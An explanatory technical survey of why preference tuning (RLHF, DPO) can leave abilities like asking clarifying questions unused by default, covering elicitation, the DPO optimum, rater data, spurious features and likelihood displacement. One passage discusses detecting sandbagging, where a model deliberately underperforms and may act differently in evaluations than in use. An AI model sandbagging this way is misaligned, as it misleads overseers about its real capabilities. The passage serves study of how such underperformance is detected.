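# When preference tuning leaves a capability unused by default: causes, elicitation, intervention and tests

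## What does it mean for a model to have an ability it does not use?

What a large language model writes depends heavily on how the request is worded, so the same model can fail a task with an ordinary prompt and succeed with a different one. When this happens, researchers say that the model has a capability it does not show by default. One possible cause of such failures is preference tuning, a stage of training in which developers adjust a model using judgements about which of two responses is better.

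Asking clarifying questions is an ability a model may have but not use by default. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), a set of test conversations, includes the request "Can you plan a 3-day trip for me?", which doesn't give a destination. An assistant model may pick a city and write an itinerary. Yet if the prompt tells the same model to check first whether the request lacks essential information, it may well notice the missing destination and ask about it.

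*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) measured this difference in ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. The models received each question twice, once with an instruction to answer it and once with an instruction to judge whether it was ambiguous. Most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge them. When told to answer, they typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The recognition scores somewhat overstate the models' ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, because several models also labelled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous.

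The models in that study, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old by now, and newer ones do not all share the habit. The default evidently varies with the developer's training. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing instructions, reports that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little.

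### What each stage of training changes

Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. The base model already has much of the knowledge and skill that the assistant will later use, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Given the trip request, it might write the next post in an imaginary travel forum.

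In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model to reproduce example responses. The model picks up the habit of answering, along with the examples' length, tone and format. It can also learn to leave out what the examples leave out. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports that in UltraChat, a widely used collection of example conversations, the assistant asked a question of any kind in only about 12% of the samples.

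Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons in which a human or AI judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices and then optimise the assistant against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Both methods keep the model close to the reference model, the version from before preference tuning. Tuning mainly changes how likely the model is to give one response rather than another, including responses it could already produce.

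If neither of the responses a judge compares asks a clarifying question, the comparison contains no direct evidence in favour of asking. If judges tend to reject the response that asks, training pushes the model away from asking. In UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. They then tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and compared its conversational moves with those of human speakers in the same dialogues. SFT had no detectable effect on how closely the timing of the model's clarifying questions matched the humans', while more DPO training was associated with a worse match.

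Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the model's work, for instance by comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. This training makes attempts that pass more probable. It can improve performance a great deal, but it rewards only what the program checks. If the program checks only final answers, the model gets no reward for asking a good question.

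People disagree about how much of a model's ability later training teaches and how much it only draws out. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay for practitioners, argues that later training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour already in the base model. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions, which supports this view. The essay concedes that later training can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. For the same reason, when a finished assistant fails a test, its training history rarely shows whether it ever had the skill.

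### Capabilities and defaults

The most useful working definitions come from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which studies models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it does so under at least one reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, since the model could look up the answers.

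Under these definitions, a capability is hidden from a given party, such as the developer or an auditor, when some prompt elicits it but that party does not know the prompt. In many models, the skill of writing clarifying questions is unexhibited but not hidden, because anyone can find a prompt that elicits it. The definitions also make it hard to establish that a capability is absent, because however many prompts an evaluator has tried, an untried one may still elicit it.

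Much depends on what counts as "reasonable", and the trip example shows where that is hard to judge. An instruction to ask a question is a fair test of whether the model can write one, because it does not provide the question. But it also settles whether to ask, so it is closer to the dictionary if the capability in dispute is telling when to ask. A fairer prompt would leave that choice to the model, as *ClarifyMT-Bench* does by telling the model to decide between answering and asking.

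Philosophers have faced a similar problem with human abilities. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something, roughly, when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they define trying in a way that does not require the model to be an agent. They also distinguish generic abilities from specific ones. For example, a batter can be able to hit home runs without being able to hit one on the next pitch. They treat the model as the function its trained parameters compute, and everything else, including the method of sampling text, as background conditions. On this view, a capability belongs to the parameters, while default behaviour also depends on the background conditions. Default behaviour here means what the model does under ordinary prompts, with no special instruction, examples or further training.

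A model can have an ability and use it by default, yet still fail because it doesn't carry out instructions reliably. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), a framework for tracking how later training alters a model, sorts its tests into CAN, WILL and HOW. CAN covers what the model can do under ideal prompting. WILL covers what it tends to do by default, including whether it answers a request that lacks necessary information. HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a required format or calling a software tool with the right arguments. A model that writes an excellent clarifying question but puts it in the wrong field of a form has failed under HOW, though an evaluator who sees only a score of zero might conclude that the model can't write such a question.

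Defaults also need a different kind of measurement. More capability never hurts on a task, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong, as the contrast between GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models suggests. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this with a hill-shaped curve:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what is acceptable for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number a sets how steep the curve's sides are, and A scales its peak to 1. If no amount of the tendency is too much, u goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1, and the formula reduces to the standard curve for a capability. Both limits matter for clarifying questions, so the intended behaviour, meaning what the developer or evaluator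 wants on ordinary prompts, is to ask at the right moments rather than as often as possible.

Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show a capability it already has. The default gap is the difference between performance under elicitation and performance by default on the same task. Subtracting the 5% in Su and Cardie's study from the 60–80% would not give this gap, because judging a question and responding to it are different tasks.

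*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a true default gap. The researchers gave search agents questions that fitted both a well-known subject and an obscure one, with the obscure one as the correct answer. The agents could ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who had the missing details. GPT-5 could ask questions over up to 20 rounds, but it asked about two on average and answered 20% correctly on a sample of 50. When it was required to ask eight questions before answering, its accuracy rose to 40%, a default gap of 20 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from the same requirement.

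In 70.5% of GPT-5's failed runs, the agent answered after asking hardly any questions, whereas 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures came from choosing the wrong candidate despite searching and asking. Deciding to ask and asking well are separate skills, and Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone produced neither, since their models either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing details. Even GPT-5's 40% was well below the 68% it reached when the benchmark supplied all the details, so an unused ability explains only part of its shortfall.

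### Four explanations of one failed test

A model that answers the trip request with a guess gets the same test score whatever the reason for the guess. It may never have learned to ask, training may have erased the ability, the ability may be present but not selected, or the model may be withholding it on purpose.

If the model never learned the ability, the base model should lack it too, and neither varied prompts nor repeated sampling should produce a success. Such evidence can support this explanation but can't prove it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that zero successes in 128 attempts still allow, at 95% confidence, a true success rate as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%. That limit applies only to the prompt the evaluator used.

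When a capability has been erased, by contrast, an earlier version of the model passes the test and the current one fails even under prompts that used to work. This pattern can still mislead. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of facts from invented biographies, and then on new facts only. Recall of one old set collapsed and later partly returned, although the model never saw those facts again. The facts must therefore have survived the collapse, even though a test at the low point would have recorded them as lost.

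In Palit and colleagues' study of factual recall, recall of old facts collapsed because the model's internal representations of them shifted in a common direction. Subtracting this shift prevented the collapse. A slower decline, fact by fact, did lasting damage. The sign that an ability has been erased is therefore that it does not return until someone teaches it to the model again. It is not yet known whether a habit such as asking questions fades in the same way.

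A model that has an ability but does not use it by default will use it when given a reasonable prompt, with no change to its parameters, and will tend to stop when the prompt is removed. Its failures also tend to be of the same kind. A model that could not recognize ambiguity at all would presumably choose more or less at random between asking a clarifying question and answering, whereas the models in Su and Cardie's study nearly always answered.

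A test score below chance can reveal sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model with no relevant knowledge should score about 25%, and a significantly lower score implies that it can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning to detect patients who feign impairment. However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models instructed to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, so a model that scores at chance may still be sandbagging. Recovery under elicitation does not prove sandbagging either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a single correct demonstration restored the performance of models built to underperform, but sometimes also improved models that were not. Comparing performance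 in evaluations and everyday use gives better evidence, because preference tuning should produce the same default in both, while a model that underperforms strategically has reason to treat them differently.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

An evaluator who mistakes an unused ability for a missing one will underestimate the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes avoiding such underestimates as the main purpose of elicitation in safety work, because a user may later find a prompt that the evaluator did not. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, reports that people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release.

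Developers who mistake an unused ability for a missing one may train the wrong skill. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy on a benchmark of fully specified searches rose sevenfold over 15 months while accuracy on their ambiguous questions hardly changed, so better searching did not by itself lead to more asking. A developer who took GPT-5's low score to mean that it couldn't question a user might collect thousands of example dialogues to teach it how. Some of that effort would go into teaching a skill that GPT-5 already showed when it was required to ask eight questions, and its decisions about whether to ask, where most of its failures began, might not change.

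## Why can correct preference tuning still leave the intended behaviour unselected?

Preference tuning can produce a model that guesses when it should ask, even when the optimisation has no errors. Suppose the optimiser always finds the model with the best possible score on the training objective. Any remaining failure must then come from the objective or the preference data.

### The model that perfect tuning produces

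Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from the objective that RLHF already used. For a prompt x, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y, E is the average over the responses that π generates, and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses. A larger β penalises this divergence more strongly, which keeps the model closer to π_ref.

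The solution takes only a few steps. Put both terms under one average and divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum. The task is now to minimise

E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability. The products π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) do not add up to 1, so call their sum Z(x) and divide by it to get a proper probability distribution:

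π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference model with each response's probability scaled according to its reward. DPO has the same optimum.

No finite reward can bring a probability down to zero, so a behaviour that tuning disfavours becomes rarer without disappearing. Comparing two responses makes Z(x) cancel, and taking logarithms gives

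log-odds after tuning = log-odds before tuning + (difference in reward) / β

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this equation to work out when a rare behaviour overtakes a common one. The rare behaviour's reward advantage, divided by β, has to exceed the common behaviour's initial lead in log-odds. Near that threshold, a small change in reward shifts a lot of probability, so a behaviour can seem to appear suddenly even though it was already within the model's accessible support, their term for what a model can produce in practice.

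### From rater agreement to behaviour

Developers cannot observe rewards directly, only which response people choose. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the share a of raters who prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

a = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Rearranging gives a reward difference of log(a/(1 − a)). Substituting this into the log-odds equation yields a formula that Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove for both RLHF and DPO:

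odds after tuning = odds before tuning × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β)

Suppose that, given the request for a three-day trip, the reference model asks about the destination 2% of the time and answers directly 98% of the time. The odds of asking are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. If 60% of raters favour the question, a/(1 − a) is 1.5. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the odds are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7. They rise to about 1.18, and the tuned model asks 54% of the time. With β = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the odds are multiplied by 2.25 and the model asks about 4% of the time.

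| Raters who favour the question | Model asks, β = 0.1 | Model asks, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 55% | 13% | 3% |
| 60% | 54% | 4% |
| 70% | 99% | 10% |

Neither value of β is unusual, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Asking becomes the more common response only when the share of raters who prefer it passes about 59.6% with β = 0.1, or 87.5% with β = 0.5. A correctly tuned model may therefore hardly ever ask the question even when a solid majority of raters want it to. If raters are evenly split, the tuned model asks as often as the reference model did, not half the time.

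Lowering β is an imperfect fix because it magnifies mild preferences against a behaviour as well as for it. With 45% support for asking, the smaller β cuts the rate of asking from 2% to 0.3%. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the KL penalty also keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and helps keep its responses varied.

The calculation treats asking and answering as single responses, but it also applies to groups of responses if every response in a group earns the same reward. It requires knowing what share of all raters would prefer the question, whereas most preference datasets record one person's choice or only the majority's verdict. If all raters preferred the question, the odds would go to infinity, but Chen and colleagues caution that one rater's choice is not evidence of unanimity.

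Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption too. It puts all responses on one scale and treats the share of raters who prefer a response as a measure of how much better it is. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model implies that about 69% prefer A to C. It also gives a question that 60% of users badly need no more weight than one that 60% slightly prefer.

Chen and colleagues applied their formula to pairs of responses that several people had rated. For Gemma-7B-IT, an assistant model from Google, they calculated how often perfect tuning would make the preferred response more probable than the other. Across the values of β they tried, the median was 93% of pairs and the minimum was 67%. In the real model, the preferred response was more probable in 40% of pairs, because actual tuning often fails to reverse an ordering that the reference model had wrong.

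### Pairs that do not isolate the behaviour

In the standard procedure, the developer samples two responses from the reference model and raters compare them. If the model asks a clarifying question in 2% of its responses to ambiguous requests, 96% of the pairs on those requests will contain two direct answers. Only about 4% will compare a question with an answer, and so provide direct evidence of whether raters prefer asking or answering. The proportion would be even lower in a general dataset, because many requests need no clarification.

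Without these mixed pairs, any reward gap between asking and answering would fit the data equally well, because adding the same bonus to every question's reward would not change comparisons between two answers or between two questions. The gap the model learns would then depend on how it generalises from other comparisons, including those in which the fuller answer won.

In a mixed pair, such as a one-line question and a two-page itinerary, the responses differ in length, tone and formatting as well as in whether they ask, and the rater's choice does not show which difference decided it. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025) call such preferences underspecified and test how much harm they do.

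In one study, researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. For one dataset, GPT-4-turbo lightly revised the model's own answers. For another, it wrote new answers from scratch. In both, GPT-4-turbo's answers were treated as better than the model's. Although the preferred answers came from the same stronger model, token overlap within pairs was 43% for the revised answers and only 24% for the newly written ones.

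D'Oosterlinck and colleagues then measured accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The best checkpoint scored 5 percentage points below the original model after DPO on the unrevised pairs, and about half a point above it after DPO on the revised pairs. They also designed a training objective to explicitly raise the probability of preferred responses. With this objective, training on the revised pairs raised accuracy by 7.65 points, while training on the unrevised pairs still lowered it.

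SFT on the new answers alone raised the best score by about 2.5 points, so the harm came from comparing them with responses that differed in too many ways. MixEval-Hard does not test whether a model asks questions, but the experiment suggests that a better pair for the trip request would have two responses of similar length and tone that differ only in whether they ask for the destination.

### Features that go together in the training data

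Collecting more pairs may not solve this problem, because the irrelevant differences often do not vary at random. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) describes reward models that score well by exploiting verbosity or an agreeable tone, which correlate with raters' choices but do not make a response better. Raters may also favour familiar-sounding text, which can narrow the range of answers a model gives.

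Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse what DPO does with such features. In their mathematical model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Some features determine its quality, and others, which they call spurious, merely accompany quality in the training data. DPO then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between winning and losing responses. With one feature of each kind, and small differences in score, their equations make the weight on the spurious feature proportional to

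μ_s − (Σ_sc / Σ_cc) · μ_c

μ_s and μ_c are the average amounts by which winning responses exceed losing ones in the spurious feature and the relevant feature. Σ_sc measures how far the differences in the two features go together, and Σ_cc measures the size of the differences in the relevant feature. The first term reflects a direct bias, such as winning responses being longer on average. The second is what Moya and colleagues call leakage, in which the spurious feature receives weight meant for the relevant one.

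More data from the same source would make estimates of these quantities more precise but wouldn't change the quantities themselves, so a spurious weight remains even with unlimited data. It is harmless while the correlation holds but can cause errors on prompts where it doesn't.

Under the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, but it is zero when the two terms cancel. They cancel if the spurious feature's average lead is exactly what its correlation with the relevant feature predicts. This happens, for example, when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and consider only relevant features, and the tuned model represents all of those features. Correlation alone therefore need not mislead a perfect optimiser, but the optimiser is misled when, for example, raters respond to length itself or the model lacks a good representation of what they value.

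This problem plausibly affects clarifying questions. On most requests, a complete answer is also the most helpful response, so a model that gives weight to completeness will usually choose well. On the trip request, a clarifying question would be more helpful, but the same weight favours an itinerary for a city the user never mentioned.

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose tie training. The developer collects pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features, picks the "winner" of each pair at random, and mixes these ties into the ordinary preference data. If m is the model's reward margin between the two tied responses, the average loss is

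−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where σ is again the logistic function. This is smallest when m is zero. Because the responses match in every relevant feature, training can shrink the margin only by reducing the weight on the spurious ones. In a simple version of the theory, suppose that ties make up a quarter of the data and that their spurious differences have five times the variance of those in ordinary pairs. The spurious weight then falls to at most 37.5% of its former size.

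To test this, the researchers had a small language model choose between pairs of invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on quality but correlated with it in the training data. After ordinary DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time while the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it, and 64% when they reversed it. When the training data included ties, the figures were 92%, 83% and 87%.

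The gains are large, but the experiment is artificial because the researchers knew which features were spurious and could construct ties to match. A developer working with real conversations must find responses of equal quality, and a judge misled by length will choose the wrong ones. Moya and colleagues describe building ties systematically and at scale as an open problem.

Some ties are also more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses equal reward, and that some ties can increase reliance on spurious features. Choosing ties where the model's rewards for the two responses differ widely took fewer ties than random selection to reduce this reliance by a similar amount.

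For clarifying questions, the effect of a tie would also depend on which responses are tied. A tie between two equally good questions of different lengths could weaken a bias towards length. A tie between a question and a direct answer would teach the model to reward them equally, which would leave asking at 2%, as with the evenly split vote. Tie training can remove a bias against a behaviour, but making a rare behaviour common still requires ordinary preferences in its favour.

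### Raters who see only one turn

Preferences for clarifying questions may be hard to obtain, because the benefit of a question comes later in the conversation. A rater comparing single responses sees a ready-to-use itinerary and a question that has not yet led to anything. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that this is why assistants so often presume one interpretation of an ambiguous request. They tested a way of labelling preferences that takes later turns into account.

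The data were short factual questions to which different annotators had given different correct answers. Each answer stood for a user with a particular interpretation in mind. When the model proposed a clarifying question, a simulated user replied according to that interpretation, and the model then gave its final answer. A clarifying question was scored by the share of users who received the answer they expected, and a direct answer by the share of users it satisfied immediately. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

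Suppose half of the people asking about a "football" record mean soccer and half mean American football. The best single answer satisfies half of them. A good clarifying question can satisfy everyone, so it wins the comparison.

The researchers first trained models that always asked a clarifying question. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two candidate questions. One used a standard reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and the other used their own method of scoring questions by later outcomes. F1, which measures how well the final answers matched those users expected, was about 4 to 6 points higher with outcome scoring in all three base models. This supports the claim that single-turn judgements are poor at recognising useful questions. It does not show directly that they favour answers over questions, because both candidates in each comparison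 were questions.

In a further experiment, the model could choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly. After SFT alone, the Llama 2 version asked on 12% of the test questions. After DPO with the outcome-based preferences, it asked on 56%, and its F1 rose from 21.3 to 24.3. Each set of candidates contained six clarifying questions and one direct answer, so this training also supplied pairs that match a question against an answer, which ordinary sampling seldom produces. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of better labels from that of these pairs.

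Zhang and colleagues got the model to ask more questions, but had much less success in teaching it which requests needed one. The model's decisions about when to ask matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for a baseline that asked equally often but at random. It did somewhat better at recognising when a direct answer would be correct.

### What a ranking leaves out

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that preference tuning can leave a model far from the best it could do, even if raters see the full outcome, never make a mistake, and compare as many pairs as the developer wants. This is because a ranking records which response is better but not by how much.

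An example from their paper can be adapted to clarifying questions. Suppose a model receives three requests it cannot tell apart, so it must handle them all the same way. Two users intend a common interpretation and one intends a rarer one. A correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth 0, and asking is always worth 0.9 because it leads to the right answer after a short delay.

| User's meaning | Guess the common one | Guess the rare one | Ask |
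|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Common | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Rare | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |

Asking is by far the best policy, but it is never the best response to an individual request. In a direct comparison, it loses to the common guess two times out of three. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. Under this rule, the common guess beats asking by 4 points to 3. In the earlier formula, with β = 0.1, the rate of asking would fall from 2% to about 0.002% if only one third of raters preferred it.

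The general theorem assumes that a model has a fixed repertoire of m strategies from pretraining, and that tuning changes only which strategy it uses for which request. It also assumes that there are far more possible requests than strategies or internal states for distinguishing requests, so the model must treat some different requests alike. For any such model and any training algorithm that receives only rankings, there is some set of true values for which the best achievable model outperforms the tuned one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show that a typical task comes close to this gap.

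This is also consistent with the standard Bradley–Terry model. If raters' choices vary exactly as that model predicts, the amount of disagreement reveals the size of the reward difference, and rankings can be enough. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real disagreement is this informative, and they prove that a version of Bradley–Terry with a different scoring rule still leaves a large gap. In the example with three requests, the disagreement arises because users mean different things, so it does not measure how much better one response is.

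To test whether preferences work against cautious strategies in practice, the researchers studied backtracking, in which a model reconsiders its earlier steps while solving a problem. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct solution that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, preferred the direct solution in a substantial majority of cases. The sample is small, and a language model is an imperfect substitute for human raters. Still, backtracking is much like asking in that it takes extra time whenever it is used but helps with only some requests.

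Developers who know which behaviour they want can tell raters to reward it. When they do not know, a few numerical scores can help. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that needs only about log² m scores to keep the loss within a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues' labelling scheme also uses numbers, averaging each response's success across users before turning the results into preferences. In the example of the three requests, the common guess would satisfy two users and the question would satisfy all three, so the scheme would favour the question.

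## Why does the optimiser miss what the preference data ask for?

Training on preference data that clearly favour a behaviour can still fail to make it the default, because training usually stops well short of the optimum assumed in the last section. The optimiser takes a limited number of small steps, and a step can lower the loss without making the preferred response more likely.

### How far the loss has to fall

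Suppose that, for a prompt x, raters preferred response y_w to response y_l. The DPO loss on this pair is

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)) + log(π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x))])

The log-ratio containing π belongs to the model in training. Call it m. It is positive when that model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The log-ratio containing π_ref belongs to the reference model and stays fixed throughout training. Call it c. It is positive when the reference model favoured the rejected response. The loss is then

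L = −log σ(β(m + c))

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so m = −c and the two terms cancel. Every pair therefore starts with a loss of −log σ(0), or 0.693, whether or not the reference model ranked it correctly. From then on, the loss reflects how far the model has improved on the reference model, not whether the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one.

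Chen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. The model ranks a pair correctly when m is at least zero, and at m = 0 the loss is −log σ(βc). The ranking is therefore correct only once the loss on that pair has fallen to −log σ(βc) or lower. With β = 0.1, the thresholds are:

| Reference model's lead for the rejected response (c) | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Pull of the pair at that point, relative to the start |
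|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.474 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 24% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1% |

The last column follows from the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair influences training. The slope's size is β · σ(−β(m + c)), so a pair's influence shrinks as m rises, even while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. A pair with c = 50 has almost no influence by the time the model is about to rank it correctly.

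A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an average difference of only 0.1 per token over 200 tokens can give the rejected response a lead of c = 20. That lead makes it about 485 million times as probable as the preferred response. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones.

To see how often rankings flip in practice, they trained three models on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. In a run with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs when validation loss was lowest. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the gap on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Longer training flipped more pairs, but only after the model had begun to overfit.

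Released models had the same weakness in 2024. Most of the tuned models that Chen and colleagues tested, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On a dataset with several raters per pair, they fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of what perfect optimisation would typically achieve. Reference models ranked pairs poorly too, and fine-tuning them on the preferred responses alone helped little.

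### Ranking a response is not the same as writing it

Ranking accuracy compares the probabilities of two fixed texts, so it can be a poor guide to what a model writes. For the three-day trip request, a model might give a one-line question a log-probability of −15 and any particular two-page itinerary −300, because the itinerary has many more tokens. The model would rank the question first but could still write an itinerary 98% of the time. Since c would be negative from the start, DPO would have no ranking to correct, and the model would still answer by default.

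Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They also measured win rate, which is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's own responses to another model's. Early in DPO training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Once the model had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, which compares offline training, which uses a fixed set of responses, with online training, which keeps sampling new responses from the model as it changes. The offline models were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, but they wrote worse responses. The two abilities showed little correlation across the experiments.

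Low ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves badly. But it does show that DPO training can lower the loss without reversing the reference model's preferences.

### When both responses lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −10, and training takes the preferred response to −12 and the rejected one to −20. The gap has grown by 8, which lowers the loss, but the preferred response is now about a seventh as probable as before.

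Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Since probabilities must add up to 1, other responses gain what the preferred response loses. This is harmless if the gains go to equally good responses, such as the same answer in different words, but they call it catastrophic if the gains go to much worse ones.

They produced the catastrophic kind with a single prompt, in which the model had to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained.

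The cause is in the model's last layer, which scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the model's internal state and that token's vector. A DPO step moves the state along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two vectors are similar, much of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point towards some other token.

Some invented vectors make this concrete. Let the first number stand for agreement and the second for how usual the word is as a short reply:

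- No = (−1, 1)
- Never = (−2, 0)
- Yes = (1, 1)

"No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), which is also the vector for "Yes". A small step in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by two units, leaves that of "No" unchanged and lowers that of "Never" by two. "No" becomes more probable relative to "Never", but its own probability falls if "Yes" was more probable than "Never" before the step. Real training also changes the token vectors, which helps the preferred token, so displacement does not always occur.

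For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that predicts which pairs cause displacement. It uses the model's hidden embeddings, the internal states from which it predicts each token. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred response and H⁻ their sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly.

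To test the score, the researchers took 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at each of five CHES levels and trained models on each group separately. The preferred responses' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. CHES measures similarity in how a particular model represents the text, so a person reading the pairs may not be able to spot the harmful ones.

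Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make models refuse more unsafe requests, but the models refused fewer. For each request, the researchers sampled two responses from the model and labelled a refusal as better than a response that complied. If both refused or both complied, they used a general reward model to choose the better one. Training on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. These figures are for the training requests, and refusals fell by similar amounts on new ones.

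The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Training on such a pair lowers the probability of one refusal in favour of another that the model represents in much the same way, and some of the lost probability went to compliant responses. Training only on pairs of two compliant responses had the same effect.

The trip request has the same imbalance, because nearly every pair the reference model generates would contain two direct answers. We can't tell from the refusal result whether displacement would raise or lower the rate of asking. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless in that setting.

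### Where the lost probability goes
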